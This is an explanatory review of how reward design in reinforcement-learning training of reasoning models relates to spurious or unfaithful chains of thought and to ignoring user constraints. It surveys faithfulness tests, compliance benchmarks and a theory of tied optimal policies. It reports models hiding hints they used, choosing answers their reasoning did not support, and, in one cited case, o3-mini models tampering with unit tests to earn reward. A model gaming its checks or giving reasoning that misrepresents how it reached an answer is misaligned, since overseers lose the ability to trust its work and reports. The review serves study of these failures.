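# Reward design against spurious reasoning and instruction disobedience in reasoning models

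## What are spurious reasoning and instruction disobedience, and how are reasoning models trained?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker (a rule, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics and programming, the score mostly depends on whether the final answer is correct, so a response can earn full marks despite two kinds of failure. In spurious reasoning, the answer is correct but the chain of thought is flawed or had no part in producing it. Instruction disobedience is failure to follow the user's constraints, such as a length limit or a required language, even if the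 answer is correct. Reward design is meant to remove both failures by changing what the score depends on.

Suppose a user asks a model to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and to reply in French, in under 50 words. The total is 5050. In output A, the chain of thought pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, finds fifty pairs that each sum to 101, and multiplies 50 by 101. The final answer is a short French sentence containing 5050. Output B has the same final answer, but its chain of thought claims that there are 101 numbers with a mean of 50, and multiplies 101 by 50. There are actually 100 numbers with a mean of 50.5, and the two errors cancel. The sum is famous, so a model could well recall the total from its training text and make up two factors to fit. Output C uses the same sound reasoning as A, but its final answer gives 5050 in 120 words of English. A program that only looks for 5050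 in the final answer accepts all three outputs.

B is an example of spurious reasoning, and C is an example of instruction disobedience. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical analysis of how optimal behaviour depends on the reward, traces both to a "clever slacker", a model that does only what its reward requires. On this account, A, B and C are degenerate optima, which are different behaviours that earn the same maximal reward.

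B is made up, but real outputs resemble it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) categorized the flawed derivations behind correct answers from a small model trained on final answers alone. They illustrate the categories with a solver who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two 6s, and one who finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. In one actual output, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair with no derivation, tested it for n = 1, and declared it the solution for every n. Mang and colleagues call such a leap a miracle step.

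### Reinforcement learning on text

Researchers apply reinforcement learning to text by treating writing as a sequence of choices. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual setup. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, which is added to the text to form the next state. The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, and hence to each complete output. A complete output, consisting of a chain of thought and a final answer, is called a solution. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

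*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one such training run fairly fully. For the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each training step used 32 questions, and the policy wrote 16 solutions to each, with enough randomness that they differed. Rule-based programs scored all 512 solutions by comparing mathematical answers with the known result and running code against test cases. They added an equally weighted format reward for placing the chain of thought between set tags, but no part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was right. An update made the better-scoring solutions more probable, and the next step began from the changed policy. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

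The update rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. Its central quantity is the advantage, a measure of how much better one solution scored than the others written for the same prompt. For G solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

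Suppose a group contains the outputs A, B and C from above and a fourth, D, which finds fifty pairs but wrongly sums each to 100 and answers 5000 in a short French sentence. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58, and D gets −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73. The update therefore makes A, B and C more probable and D less probable. With an outcome reward, GRPO also assigns a solution's advantage to every token in it, so B's false statement that there are 101 numbers gets the same positive advantage as A's sound pairing.

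Only differences in reward within a group affect the update. If D had also been correct, all four advantages would have been zero. The same holds for failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group adds little to the update when the reward function gives most of its solutions the same score, however many of them are wrong. So if every solution in a group resembles either A or B, an outcome reward does not move the policy from B towards A.

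The advantages enter a larger objective, which training maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of solution i under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that sampled it. The clip term removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much.

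The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the trained policy from moving away from a reference model, normally the one that training started from. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. GRPO estimates it from the sampled text as $u - \ln u - 1$, where u is the reference model's probability for a piece of text divided by the trained policy's. The estimate is zero if the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 if the policy's is twice the reference model's, and about 1.4 if it is ten times as high. This estimate is then multiplied by a coefficient β, which DeepSeek-AI set to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged large changes within each 400-step stretch but did not tie the final model to the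 original.

According to Xu, the KL penalty serves two purposes. It preserves the starting model's command of language, and among policies with equal reward it selects the one closest to that model. However, a policy close to the starting model is not necessarily sound. For example, if the starting model tends to answer in English whatever language the user asks for, the penalty favours C over A.

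### Outcome, process and compliance rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. With x for the prompt, y for the solution, a(y) for its final answer and a* for the correct one, the usual form is

$$R_{\mathrm{outcome}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[a(y) = a^*]$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if it does not. A process reward depends on the steps of the chain of thought. Pan and colleagues write the total over K steps as

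$$R_{\mathrm{process}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})$$

where $\tau_k$ marks the end of step k, so that the score of a step can depend on the prompt and on all the text up to that point. Often the scores come from a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores each reasoning step. A compliance reward is a reward for obeying the user's stated constraints. For m constraints, a simple version is the share of them that the solution obeys:

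$$R_{\mathrm{compliance}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[y \text{ obeys constraint } j]$$

Such a term can give partial credit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, so for its successor DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language.

Suppose each chain of thought in the worked example is split into three steps, the last of which is the multiplication. Each correct step earns 1/K, and each wrong step earns nothing. The four outputs then score as follows.

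| Output | Total given | Outcome | Process | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, short, in French | 5050 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: two false premises, short, in French | 5050 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C: sound, 120 words, in English | 5050 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: one false premise, short, in French | 5000 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

D has the wrong answer but gets a higher process score than B, which has the right one. Anyone who adds the columns together has to decide how much reward to give a wrong answer with mostly sound reasoning. GRPO normalises the sum within each group, so each column's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within that group.

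Process rewards also change how training assigns credit to tokens. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so tokens in the same solution can have different advantages. This requires a checker that can judge individual steps. For reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for either answers or steps, because it had observed reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

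### Validity, faithfulness and consistency

A process reward would mark B down for its false premises. But if a model recalled 5050 at once and then wrote out A's pairing argument, every step would score as correct even though the steps did not produce the answer. Xu's definition of spurious reasoning includes both a chain of thought that is logically flawed and one that has no causal link to the result. These defects are different, because reasoning is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) proposes that evaluations treat validity and faithfulness as targets in their own right, arguing that answer accuracy gives little help in diagnosing how a model arrived at a solution. A third property, consistency, requires only that the text support the answer stated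 at the end.

B can be faithful. If a model miscounts, actually multiplies 101 by 50 and reports the product, its reasoning is invalid but produced the answer. If another model recalls the total and then prints the same text, its reasoning is neither valid nor faithful. Both versions are consistent because the text leads to the final number. If D's chain of thought, which arrives at 5000, came before a final answer of 5050, the two would be inconsistent, but an outcome reward would still be 1.

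A competent reader can check whether reasoning is valid from the text alone, and most measurements use human or model graders to do this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether such graders can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that the whole solution is correct. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that approves everything scores zero.

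There is less agreement on how strict the grader should be. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that includes correct results with flawed derivations, has the grader judge the process and the result separately. The process counts as correct unless the grader finds a fundamental error, such as a false statement or a miscalculation. Missing steps count only as imperfections, so a response that skips straight to the right result might pass. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, treats such gaps under a separate criterion, coherence. For example, a step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing earlier explains the 42, even if a reader could derive it.

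Faithfulness is harder to assess because two models can print the same text for different reasons. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) notes that even a chain of thought matching the correct one could be an explanation after the fact, so it defines faithfulness by intervention. In the worked example, an experimenter would change "101" to "102" in A's chain of thought and let the model finish. A model that computes from its own text would answer 5100, while one that goes straight from the prompt to the total would still answer 5050. *LIFT* (2025) measures faithfulness as the fall in the answer's log-probability when someone alters a step. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1, and if it does not change, the score is 0. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates sufficiency (the chain of thought contains the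 information needed for the answer) from necessity (the model uses it). The pairing argument written for show is sufficient but not necessary.

Other tests alter the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who planted hints at an answer and found that models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. How often models mention the hint seems to depend greatly on the kind of hint, so a rate measured with one kind is a poor guide to a model's faithfulness in general. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

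Mang and colleagues had their model output only a final answer, with no chain of thought, and collected its 64 most probable candidates. Across four benchmarks, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. It was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, against 63% for other flawed derivations. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 64 distinct random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The result shows that the model could often have reached the answer without the reasoning, but it does not prove that the model did so in any given solution.

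To check consistency, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) uses a second model to identify which answer each part of an output supports. The output passes if the parts agree, or if a later part explicitly identifies and justifies its departure from an earlier one. The second model's labels closely matched those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.952. *RFEval* then inserts flawed reasoning for a different answer at the start of the tested model's chain of thought, and checks whether the model's further reasoning or its answer changes. It counts a model as faithful on a problem only if the inserted text changes the reasoning or answer and the outputs with and without that text are both consistent. A model that spots the inserted error, explains it and returns to its original answer therefore counts as unfaithful, although most users would welcome the correction.

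Papers define "faithful" differently. Han and colleagues include consistency in their definition. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) includes validity, requiring the process to be procedurally correct as well as causally tied to the answer. A model that miscounts and then actually reaches output B by multiplying is faithful by the measure in *LIFT* but unfaithful by the definition in *Scaling Latent Reasoning*.

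## How common are the two failures, and does reward training cause them?

Disobedience is easier to count than spurious reasoning, because a program can check whether a response is in French or under 50 words. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that adds such constraints to 420 mathematics problems, ranging from primary-school exercises to AIME questions. Each problem comes with one to three of 15 constraints, which limit the response's length, require a certain language or keyword, govern formatting (such as no commas or exactly three bullet points), or fix how the response begins or ends. The soft score is the share of a problem's constraints that the response meets. The hard score is 1 if the response meets them all and 0 otherwise. Output C broke both of the user's constraints, so it would score 0 on both measures. If its 120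 words had been in French, its soft score would be 0.5 and its hard score would still be 0.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did best, averaging 50.71% on the hard score and 67.06% on the soft score. Three models had hard scores below 10%. The constraints also made most models worse at mathematics. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71.43% of the problems without them and 64.29% with them.

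Across the 23 models, reasoning ability and obedience seem to go together, although Fu and colleagues conclude that they conflict. The five models with the highest hard scores each solved at least 68% of the unconstrained problems, while the three with the lowest solved at most 47%. Fu and colleagues also point out that, for four models, responses that were both correct and fully compliant were rarer than responses that were only correct or only compliant. This could happen even if correctness and compliance were independent. For example, Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.14% of the constrained problems and had a hard score of 27.86%. Under independence, about 9% of its responses would be correct and compliant, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

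### Compliance before and after training

Comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence about cause. Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version of each model using GRPO with an outcome reward, and another using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate 18,000 correct solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Accuracy in the table is averaged over several mathematics benchmarks.

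| Starting model | Hard score at start | Hard score after fine-tuning | Hard score after GRPO | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 1.21 | 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 10.48 | 13.59 | 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 8.33 | 18.91 | 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 7.85 | 20.68 | 32.61 |

All four hard scores fell after GRPO, but only Qwen2.5-7B's fell by much. It fully complied with 67 prompts before training and 44 after, a drop of about 2.3 standard errors if the prompts are treated as independent samples. Qwen2.5-1.5B fully complied with two fewer prompts, and the two Math models with four and eight fewer. Chance could easily explain these three smaller drops. Differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

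The low starting scores make these results harder to interpret. A model that fully complies on one prompt in ten cannot get much worse, and some of its successes may be accidental. For example, a model that always writes short answers will satisfy a 500-word limit even if it ignores the instruction. If training makes its answers longer, it will start to break the limit without having become less obedient.

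Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, lowered three of the four hard scores more than GRPO did, so the outcome reward is not the only part of reasoning-oriented training that can reduce compliance. Response length is a plausible common factor. Fu and colleagues also continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the same outcome reward but different limits on response length, and gave no reward to responses that exceeded the limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the hard score rose from 17.14% to 19.05% and accuracy fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a limit of about 8,000, the hard score fell to 14.29% and accuracy rose to 39.82%.

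One explanation is that a long chain of thought puts more text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the chain of thought, without further training. The hard score of Qwen3-32B rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

### Compliance with and without a chain of thought

If writing out reasoning is enough to lower compliance, the effect should also appear in models not trained to reason. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Thinking Fails* by changing only the prompt. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with simple, checkable constraints, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. Meta's Llama-3-8B fell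 from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval.

Two of the comparisons include models trained to reason. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% when it answered directly and 84.3% when the prompt asked for reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, scored 83.3%. About half of the small gap between V3 and R1 therefore appears when V3 is simply prompted to reason, without any reasoning-oriented training.

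Li and colleagues also read through the responses. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON (a structured data format) or use the letter q six times. It hurt when models focused on content and forgot a word limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language. When models reasoned first, they also gave less attention weight to the words of the constraint while writing the answer, which Li and colleagues offer as a partial explanation. Reward training could still contribute indirectly, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and longer reasoning may lower compliance even if nothing in the reward discourages following instructions.

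Some reasoning models comply well with instructions. In *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), researchers at the company Yellow.ai gave 13 models 600 business queries, along with instructions on scope, format, tone and procedure, and counted the violations. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 had the fewest, with 660. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,202 without thinking and 1,094 with it, or 9% fewer. The researchers conclude that reasoning improves compliance across model families, but their counts are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had 731 violations, fewer than the reasoning models o4-mini (812) and DeepSeek-R1 (1,061). Its total may be too low, however, because Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge that counted the violations.

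Results for newer models are mixed too. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tests whether models that accept images obey the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Thinking raised scores in nearly every category for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models but often lowered them for Claude models, especially when the user's request conflicted with the system message. According to *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), an average score on IFEval can hide worse compliance with particular constraints, which fits the pattern Li and colleagues found by reading responses.

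An outcome reward may therefore lower compliance, probably in part by lengthening the chain of thought, but reasoning models don't necessarily comply less than other models. Comparisons of commercial models cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the models also differ in data and other training. GPT-5 may comply well because its developer rewarded compliance directly.

### When the reasoning does not decide the answer

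*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) isolates the effect of the training signal on spurious reasoning. The experiment used GRPO to train ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on primary-school word problems, converted into questions with four options. In the biased version of the training set, the right answer was always option A, while the unbiased version had the same options in random order. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format, but not on the reasoning. Every rewarded answer was correct in both versions, but in the biased one a model could earn the full reward by always choosing A.

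The test had 135 new questions with the options in random order. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and answered 26% of the questions correctly, close to chance. After unbiased training, it chose A 33% of the time and answered 67% correctly.

After biased training, a model could still do the arithmetic correctly but choose the wrong option. In one question, juice box A costs $4, B costs $5 more than A, and C costs $7 more than A. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that B costs $9, C costs $11 and the difference is $2, but it chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2.

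Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning–answer decoupling and measure it in two ways. For Qwen2.5-3B, a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer found decoupling in 19% of outputs, compared with none after unbiased training. GPT-4.1-mini, judging whether the reasoning supported the right answer, found it in 66%, compared with 6%. Even a model that always reasoned correctly and always chose A would show decoupling in only about 75% of outputs, because A was the right option for roughly a quarter of the questions. The exact rate is uncertain because the two methods gave such different results, but both found much more decoupling than after unbiased training.

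These test outputs have wrong answers, so they are not themselves spurious reasoning, but they show what the reward allowed during training. When A was always the correct answer, a model could write valid reasoning, choose A out of habit and receive full reward, even though the reasoning did not affect its choice.

The judge found decoupling in 10% of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, 5% from Qwen2.5-14B and 29% from Llama-3.1-8B. After 200 more training steps on unbiased questions, the rate fell to under 1% for Qwen2.5-3B but was still 25% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

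The order of training may have encouraged the decoupling. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, the answer before the reasoning in the second, and the reasoning before the answer in the third. Most of the unbiased models showed little decoupling after the same stages, so the order alone does not explain the result. The biased models might still have relied more on their reasoning if it had come first throughout.

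A reward can also reinforce bad reasoning when no one has planted a shortcut. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to play simple multi-turn games, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box onto a target. In one three-turn game, the model wrote that it needed to "push the target", although only boxes can be pushed. It then planned to push the box on the left, although the target was to the right of the box. Its moves still brought the player to the correct side, and in the third turn it pushed the box onto the target. The rewards for the three turns were −0.3, −0.3 and +1.0, a total of +0.4. In this setup, GRPO gives the whole game a single advantage, so if that total is above the group's mean, the update reinforces the false statements along with the winning push.

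That game is only one example, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Wang and colleagues report a broader trend in Sokoban, where the average reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Models trained without any reasoning succeeded about as often (20.73% against 21.48%), so the reward did little to encourage reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured such changes more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, and compared the role of its reasoning before and after. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning, cuts off the chain of thought after each token and makes the model answer at once. For a chain of T tokens, it is

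$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. If the model already gives 5050 a probability of 0.95 at the first token and stays there, CIR is zero. The second measure, sufficiency, deletes the answer from the chain of thought and asks another model to recover it, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two guesses agree.

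Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar or better accuracy, which suggests that it had never needed the chain of thought. A model that has learned to do a task without writing out its reasoning will score low on causal importance even if everything it writes is true, so a fall in this measure is not always a fault. The chain of thought would still be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

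### Evidence that outcome rewards favour valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that outcome rewards usually improve reasoning, but that a common measure, Pass@K, hides the improvement. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. Earlier studies had found that, for large K, base models catch up with the same models after reinforcement learning. One interpretation was that training only makes existing good solutions more probable. But with enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

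Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution only if its reasoning is valid as well. If S of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-S}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Of the four outputs A to D, three have the right answer, but only A and C also have valid reasoning. Pass@1 is therefore 0.75 and CoT-Pass@1 is 0.5. With two attempts, Pass@2 is 1 and CoT-Pass@2 is 5/6.

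They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the original model caught up on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that contains many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning in each solution several times, and they checked some of its verdicts by hand. They counted reasoning as valid only if it was complete, so the judge may have marked down the original model for leaving out steps as well as for making errors.

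Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that flawed reasoning often leads to a wrong answer. Let p be the share of solutions with valid reasoning, α the probability that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for flawed reasoning. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then for a large group the expected advantages in GRPO are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

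Suppose p is 0.3, α is 0.8 and β is 0.3. The mean reward is then 0.45 and σ is about 0.50, so valid reasoning has an expected advantage of about +0.70 and flawed reasoning about −0.30. On average, training favours valid reasoning, although the reward never depends on it directly. Training discourages flawed reasoning only through solutions that also get the answer wrong, which output B does not.

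This argument requires α to be greater than β. In the biased training of Mishra and colleagues, A was always the right answer, so for a model that always chose A, α and β were both 1 and the pressure disappeared. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model's existing biases happen to produce right answers. They expect β to fall during training, but their proof does not guarantee this, and β would rise if the model became better at guessing.

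Their own training run supports the argument but also shows its limits. Among correct answers, the share with valid reasoning rose from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward cannot remove these flaws from groups in which every answer is correct. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds that, in arithmetic, such training improves behaviour by changing which outputs the model produces rather than by reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors.

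The conflicting results make sense if the effect of an outcome reward depends on how often a model gets the right answer despite flawed or unused reasoning. This is probably rare on AIME problems, so rewarding answers there mostly rewards valid reasoning. It is common on tasks that a model can do without reasoning, and universal when the right answer is always A. Mishra and colleagues changed only the position of the right answer, so their experiment shows that an outcome reward can cause a model to ignore its own reasoning. We don't know how often this happens in the largest commercial models, because these training experiments cover models with at most 32 billion parameters.

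## Why can an answer-only reward be maximised by bad reasoning?

Outputs A and B in the worked example both earn an outcome reward of 1, although B's reasoning is false. Xu builds a general theory on such ties. It shows that bad reasoning can be optimal under an answer-only reward, and that a tiny change in the reward can switch which behaviour is optimal. It does not show that training will produce bad reasoning. For that to happen, something else must favour bad reasoning, such as a bias in training towards whatever is easiest to learn or towards how the starting model already behaves.

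### How a tiny change in the reward can switch the best policy

Xu's analysis centres on the optimal value Q*(s, a), which is the total reward that a model can expect if it writes token a after text s and then continues as well as possible. For text, it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

where s′ is the text with a added. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy writes only tokens with the highest value.

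These optimal values change smoothly with the reward. If two reward functions differ by at most ε at every token, their optimal values differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), because a difference k tokens ahead is discounted by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, changing the reward for each token by up to 0.001 moves an optimal value by at most 0.1. An outcome reward arrives only once, at the end, so changing it by 0.001 moves an optimal value by at most 0.001.

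The set of optimal tokens is less stable. A token that ties for best can drop out after an arbitrarily small change in the reward, so the set can shrink abruptly. Adding a token that was clearly worse than the best takes a larger change. If γ is 0.99 and the token's value is 0.2 below the best, some reward must change by at least 0.001 before the token can become optimal.

Xu proves this by construction. Suppose that tokens a₁ and a₂ tie for the highest value after some text, and that the policy always writes a₁. Xu raises the optimal value of a₂ by ε, leaves the other tied tokens alone, and solves the equation above for a reward that produces these values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most ε(1 + γ), but a₂ is now the only optimal choice, so an optimal policy must always write it. A policy that had spread its probability evenly over m tied tokens would have to move (m − 1)/m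 of that probability to a₂, which is half for two tokens and nine-tenths for ten, however small ε is.

This result depends on ties. Xu shows that the optimal policy changes continuously if every state has a single best token under the original reward and all rewards close to it. A reward of 0 or 1 makes ties very common because many different texts end in the right answer.

Real training moves towards the optimum in small steps, but GRPO can magnify a tiny difference in reward. If four solutions earn 1.001, 1, 1 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives the first an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages.

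### What an incomplete reward permits

Xu's Proposition 3.1 splits the reward that the designer really wants into two parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{true}} = R_{\mathrm{train}} + R_{\mathrm{missing}}$$

In the case of spurious reasoning, the training reward depends on the answer, and the missing part would reward valid and faithful steps. In the case of disobedience, the missing part would reward compliance. A policy that is optimal for the training reward falls short of the best possible true reward if three conditions hold:

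- At some point in the text, there is a token that is optimal under the training reward.
- Writing that token and then continuing as usual would earn more of the missing reward than the policy earns on average from that point.
- The policy has some chance of reaching that point.

The proof is short. Choosing that token costs nothing in training reward and gains some missing reward, so a better policy exists.

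Consider three solutions to the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, all of which give 5050:

- **V** is valid. It uses output A's argument of fifty pairs that each sum to 101.
- **S1** is spurious, and a checker of the steps would catch it. It uses output B's claim that there are 101 numbers with a mean of 50.
- **S2** is spurious but passes the checker. It observes that 1 + 2 = 2 × 3/2 and 1 + 2 + 3 = 3 × 4/2, concludes that the sum up to n is always n(n + 1)/2, and calculates 100 × 101/2.

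Every equation in S2 is true, but two cases do not prove a general rule. A checker that tests only the equations would find nothing wrong.

If a policy writes these solutions with probabilities v, s₁ and s₂, which sum to 1, its expected outcome reward is

$$v \cdot 1 + s_1 \cdot 1 + s_2 \cdot 1 = 1$$

A policy that always writes V, one that always writes S2 and one that mixes all three are therefore equally good under the answer-only reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over this set of policies, so the reward does not push training towards any one of them.

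Suppose the policy writes V 20% of the time, S1 20% and S2 60%, and the missing reward is 1 for valid reasoning and 0 otherwise. The policy's average missing reward is then 0.2. If V starts with a different token from the others, always choosing that token would raise this average to 1 without lowering the outcome reward, so the policy meets all three conditions. The proposition would not apply to a policy that already wrote only V, because its missing reward could not go any higher.

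A small fault in the answer checker could also break the tie in favour of the spurious solutions. If the checker misread the final number in one out of every 1,000 copies of V, but never in S1 or S2, V would earn 0.999 on average, and only spurious solutions would be optimal.

### Why a tie does not favour bad reasoning

Xu calls inventing a justification after guessing the answer a "low-effort strategy", and disobedience "the path of least resistance". Neither description follows from the propositions, which don't account for effort. A policy that always writes V is just as optimal as one that never does. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also treats a policy that the reward permits as the one that training will produce. Its proposition states that, without regularisation, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. But the proof shows only that this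 is one optimal policy, as is every mixture of correct solutions.

Discounting could penalise effort, because it favours short solutions. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.37 at the start of a 100-token solution and 0.14 at the start of a 200-token one. In Xu's model, shorter correct solutions therefore score strictly higher than longer ones. However, GRPO with an outcome reward applies no discount, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer, so training does not always favour shorter responses.

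In some apparent cases of least effort, the reward favours cheating over honest work, rather than the two being tied. Xu cites experiments in which OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. If a model cannot reliably write working code, tampering earns more reward on average than honest work.

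Wen and colleagues' formula also covers this case. Suppose half of the solutions have valid reasoning, and valid reasoning leads to the right answer 80% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 95% of the time. The expected advantage is then about −0.23 for valid reasoning and +0.23 for flawed reasoning.

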